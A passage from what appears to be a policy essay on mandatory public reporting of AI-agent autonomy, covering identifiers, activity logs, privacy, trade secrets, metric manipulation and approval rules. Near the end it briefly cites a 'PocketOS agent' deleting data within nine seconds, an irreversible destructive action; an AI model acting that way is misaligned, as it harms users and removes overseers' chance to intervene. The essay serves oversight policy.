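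Adding the missing fields would take little work, but calculating a rate of harm would also require usage figures from vendors. If high-autonomy incidents doubled in a year while unsupervised use of agents tripled, for example, each unsupervised run would have become less likely to end in an incident.

### Proposals for reporting

Anthropic's study cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues on making agents' activity more visible through agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier is a label attached to everything an agent does. It would let an API provider link the 91 requests from one turn of the shop agent, and let a website distinguish an agent's visits from its user's. An activity log records the agent's actions, so that somebody can reconstruct what happened and who approved it.

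Governments could also require laboratories to report the measures of automated AI research that some already calculate, such as Anthropic's index of how much work Claude leads. This requirement would fit naturally in SB 53, since large developers already have to assess the risks of internal use. If reporting became mandatory, someone outside the laboratory would need to check the ratings.

Independent researchers could do such checks more generally if vendors gave them access. They wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations, because a vendor could run their queries in a clean room like the one OpenAI used for its ChatGPT study.

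### The case for and against

Mandatory reporting would let the public see whether supervision of AI agents is weakening across the industry. No single vendor can show this, and a vendor may not want to. If vendors measured autonomy the same way, people could also compare products. The usual objections are that reporting could compromise privacy, reveal trade secrets, cost too much, or be manipulated.

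Privacy is a serious objection to identifiers and detailed logs because they make it easier to follow one person's activity. A large vendor could publish totals with differential privacy and almost no loss of accuracy, so privacy is a weak objection to reporting those.

Companies may reasonably want to protect some details as trade secrets, such as how a product decides when to ask permission. NHTSA's order is a workable model, under which the regulator names the few fields that a company may keep confidential and publishes the rest.

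The burden of reporting depends on what regulators ask for. California dropped a proposed requirement to describe the causes of every hard-braking event because staff would have had to write the descriptions by hand, but it kept the requirement to report the events in a standard file. Agent vendors already log turns, approvals and interruptions, so publishing totals would take them little extra work. Logging would be a bigger burden for a small firm that runs its own agent.

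The hardest objection to answer is that vendors could manipulate the statistics, and California's experience supports it. A vendor that had to report how often users interrupt its agent could lower the figure by making the stop button harder to find. If it had to report the share of actions with human approval, it could raise that share by asking permission for trivial actions. Reporting several measures together would make manipulation harder, especially if one of them were the rate of faults that people discovered later. Regulators would also have to define the measures themselves, and more precisely than California did.

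Anthropic objects to rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and cites the habits of its experienced users. It wants regulators to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and step in. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without stopping for approval, and its evidence about experienced users is weak, but confirmation fatigue is a real problem for any rule that requires constant approval.

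The argument concerns what users must do, and if anything it supports making vendors publish figures, because somebody has to measure whether people can step in. It is weaker for actions that nobody can reverse. No one watching the PocketOS agent could have reacted within nine seconds, but a required approval before the deletion might have saved the data. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls on its API are irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would interrupt people about once in every 125 calls.
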